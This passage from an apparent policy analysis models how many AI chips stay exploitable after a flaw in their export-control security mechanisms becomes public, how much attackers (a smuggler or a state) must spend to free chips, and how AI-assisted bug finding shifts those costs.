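After three years, a quarter of all computing power is still vulnerable. That is 200 units, twice the total stock at the time of the break. The vulnerable share falls only because the total grows, and the vulnerable amount stays the same until owners start retiring chips.

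Which of the two matters more depends on what the regulator wants. If the aim is to keep a rival behind the leading companies, the share is the better measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A country with 100,000 freed H100s would have matched OpenAI in 2023 but had only 6% of its computing power in 2025.

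If the aim is to stop anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, the amount of freed computing power matters more. Ansari notes that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with less computing power. The same 100,000 freed chips therefore become more useful each year, even as they fall further behind the leaders.

### Current growth and service life

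Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, doubling about every 7.6 months, and expected similar growth in 2026. Its more recent figure is slightly slower, with the capacity added each quarter doubling every nine months. If that continued, total capacity would eventually double at about the same rate.

The delay before fixed chips ship is harder to estimate. A small correction to a boot ROM requires new masks and wafers, which might take a year. A flaw that has to wait for the next generation of chips might take two. Three years after the break, the model gives these results:

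| Doubling time | Fixed chips start shipping | Vulnerable share | Vulnerable amount, relative to the whole stock at the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 12 | 25% | 2 times |
| 9 months | Month 12 | 16% | 2.5 times |
| 7.6 months | Month 12 | 11% | 3 times |
| 9 months | Month 24 | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 7.6 months | Month 24 | 33% | 9 times |

Faster growth reduces the share of chips that are vulnerable but increases their number, because manufacturers sell more flawed chips before the fix is ready. A longer delay before the fix increases both.

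By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If a flaw in all of them had become public then, and the stock had tripled in the year before fixed chips arrived, the equivalent of about 60 million H100s would have been vulnerable. This is an upper limit, since one flaw is unlikely to affect every manufacturer's chips.

The result could also be worse, because the manufacturer can't start on a fix until it learns of the flaw. If the number of flawed chips doubles every nine months, it quadruples when an attacker keeps the flaw secret for 18 months. At least one company may have been working on the usbliter8 exploit for about that long before it became public.

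Retirement eventually reduces the vulnerable amount too. If every chip lasts R months, the last vulnerable one is retired at month L + R. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. If fixed chips start shipping after one year, the last vulnerable chips would be retired four to seven years after the break.

Retirement makes little difference at first because most of the flawed chips are still fairly new. With a nine-month doubling time, a one-year delay and a four-year life, the vulnerable share after three years is 14%, compared with 16% if no chips were retired. It falls to 4% after four years and to zero after five.

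Critics quoted by SpaceDaily think AI chips realistically last two or three years, while Nvidia defends estimates of four to six. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020.

Part of the disagreement is about when a chip stops being worth running, which can be long before it fails. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip loses nearly all its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. SpaceDaily mentions a Meta study that found a physical failure rate of 9% a year, at which 57% of chips would still work after six years.

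An owner who can't legally buy newer chips may keep running old ones until they fail, and may buy the flawed chips that other companies retire. The owners least likely to exploit the flaw will therefore probably replace their chips fastest.

### The cost of freeing each chip

An attacker with a budget B who must spend c per chip can free at most B/c chips. Developing the attack usually adds a one-off cost F, which lowers the limit to (B − F)/c.

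Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Ignoring development costs, freeing each chip would have to cost more than $100,000 to keep such a project below 10,000. Ansari sets a more modest standard. For companies and private groups, breaking a chip should cost more than complying with the rules. If a state breaks its chips, the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

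A software-only break reduces c to almost zero, so the attacker can free every chip they have. A physical attack can have the same effect if it exposes something that many chips share, such as AMD's microcode key. Ansari's argument that physical attacks don't scale therefore holds only if each chip has its own secret or must be altered individually.

An attack can be cheap even if someone has to repeat it on every machine. According to a description on Bruce Schneier's blog, the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. At that rate, 100,000 machines would take 5,000 hours, or a year's work for two and a half people. TEE.fail compromises attestation and doesn't remove limits from a chip, but almost anyone with that many chips could afford an equally quick attack on a licence check.

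### A smuggler and a state

Suppose a smuggler has 500 chips and $1 million to spend on freeing them, while a state has 300,000 chips and $1 billion. If someone else has already developed the attack, they can free this many:

| Cost per chip | Smuggler | State |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 500 | 300,000 |
| $1,000 | 500 | 300,000 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Now suppose the smuggler and the state each have to develop the attack, at a cost of $50 million. The smuggler can't afford this, but may get the attack later if someone publishes it or sells it as a service. The state can still free 95,000 chips at $10,000 each, and only a high cost per chip would do much to limit it.

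The consequences differ as well. If the chips are H100s, the smuggler's 500 would be about 0.03% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The state's 300,000 would match Colossus 1, an xAI data centre that Anthropic has agreed to rent in full. One break could permanently free a single smuggler's chips without much harm to the export controls, but even an attack costing $10,000 per chip would let the state free a third of a major AI data centre.

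Many small smugglers' chips could add up to roughly the state's total, particularly if they all sell to the same country. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the exact volume of smuggling is unknown. Regulators therefore can't be sure how many smuggled chips a break would free.

CSET expects location checks, combined with physical inspections to follow up leads, to raise smugglers' costs. That could reduce the number of chips smugglers obtain, which matters most when freeing a chip costs almost nothing.

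### AI-assisted bug finding

In 2026, attackers and manufacturers can both use AI to look for flaws, as MacDonald and colleagues did in root-of-trust code. AI can also help fix flaws. The survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) cites work by Ahmad and colleagues in which language models suggested fixes for security bugs in chip designs and outperformed earlier automatic repair tools.

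These tools are most useful to a manufacturer before production, when engineers can still change the circuits. After the chips are sold, AI may help people find and patch firmware flaws faster, though the owner still has to install the patch. If the flaw is in the boot ROM or the circuits, finding it helps the attacker more than the manufacturer.

In the cost model, AI mainly lowers F, the cost of developing an attack. A smuggler could then afford a break that previously only a state could. AI has less effect on c, the cost per chip, in a physical attack, because someone still has to handle each chip.

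AI probably can't shorten the wait for fixed chips by much either, since manufacturing takes up most of it. Suppose the wait is 12 months, including two to find the cause and design a correction. With a nine-month doubling time, if AI halves those two months, the vulnerable share after three years falls from 16% to 15%.

Finding a flaw sooner can still help. At the same growth rate, a flaw that becomes public a year earlier affects 40% as many chips, provided the manufacturer learns of it when the public does and takes just as long to fix it. Manufacturers also have an advantage in finding flaws in proprietary designs, because they can give their tools the complete source code and circuit plans, which outsiders have to reconstruct.

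Chips already in use are probably the most exposed. Their designers had weaker tools for finding flaws, or none, so these chips may contain permanent flaws that today's tools can find. Newer chips should have fewer such flaws if manufacturers search for them before production. It is hard to predict how much safer newer chips will be, because we can't infer how many bugs remain from the number AI has found.

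The model of the vulnerable share also assumes that fixed chips stay secure. If AI tools found a new permanent flaw in the latest chips every year, and each fix took a year to reach the market, every chip in use would always have at least one known flaw. Replacing chips faster would then give regulators no lasting advantage.
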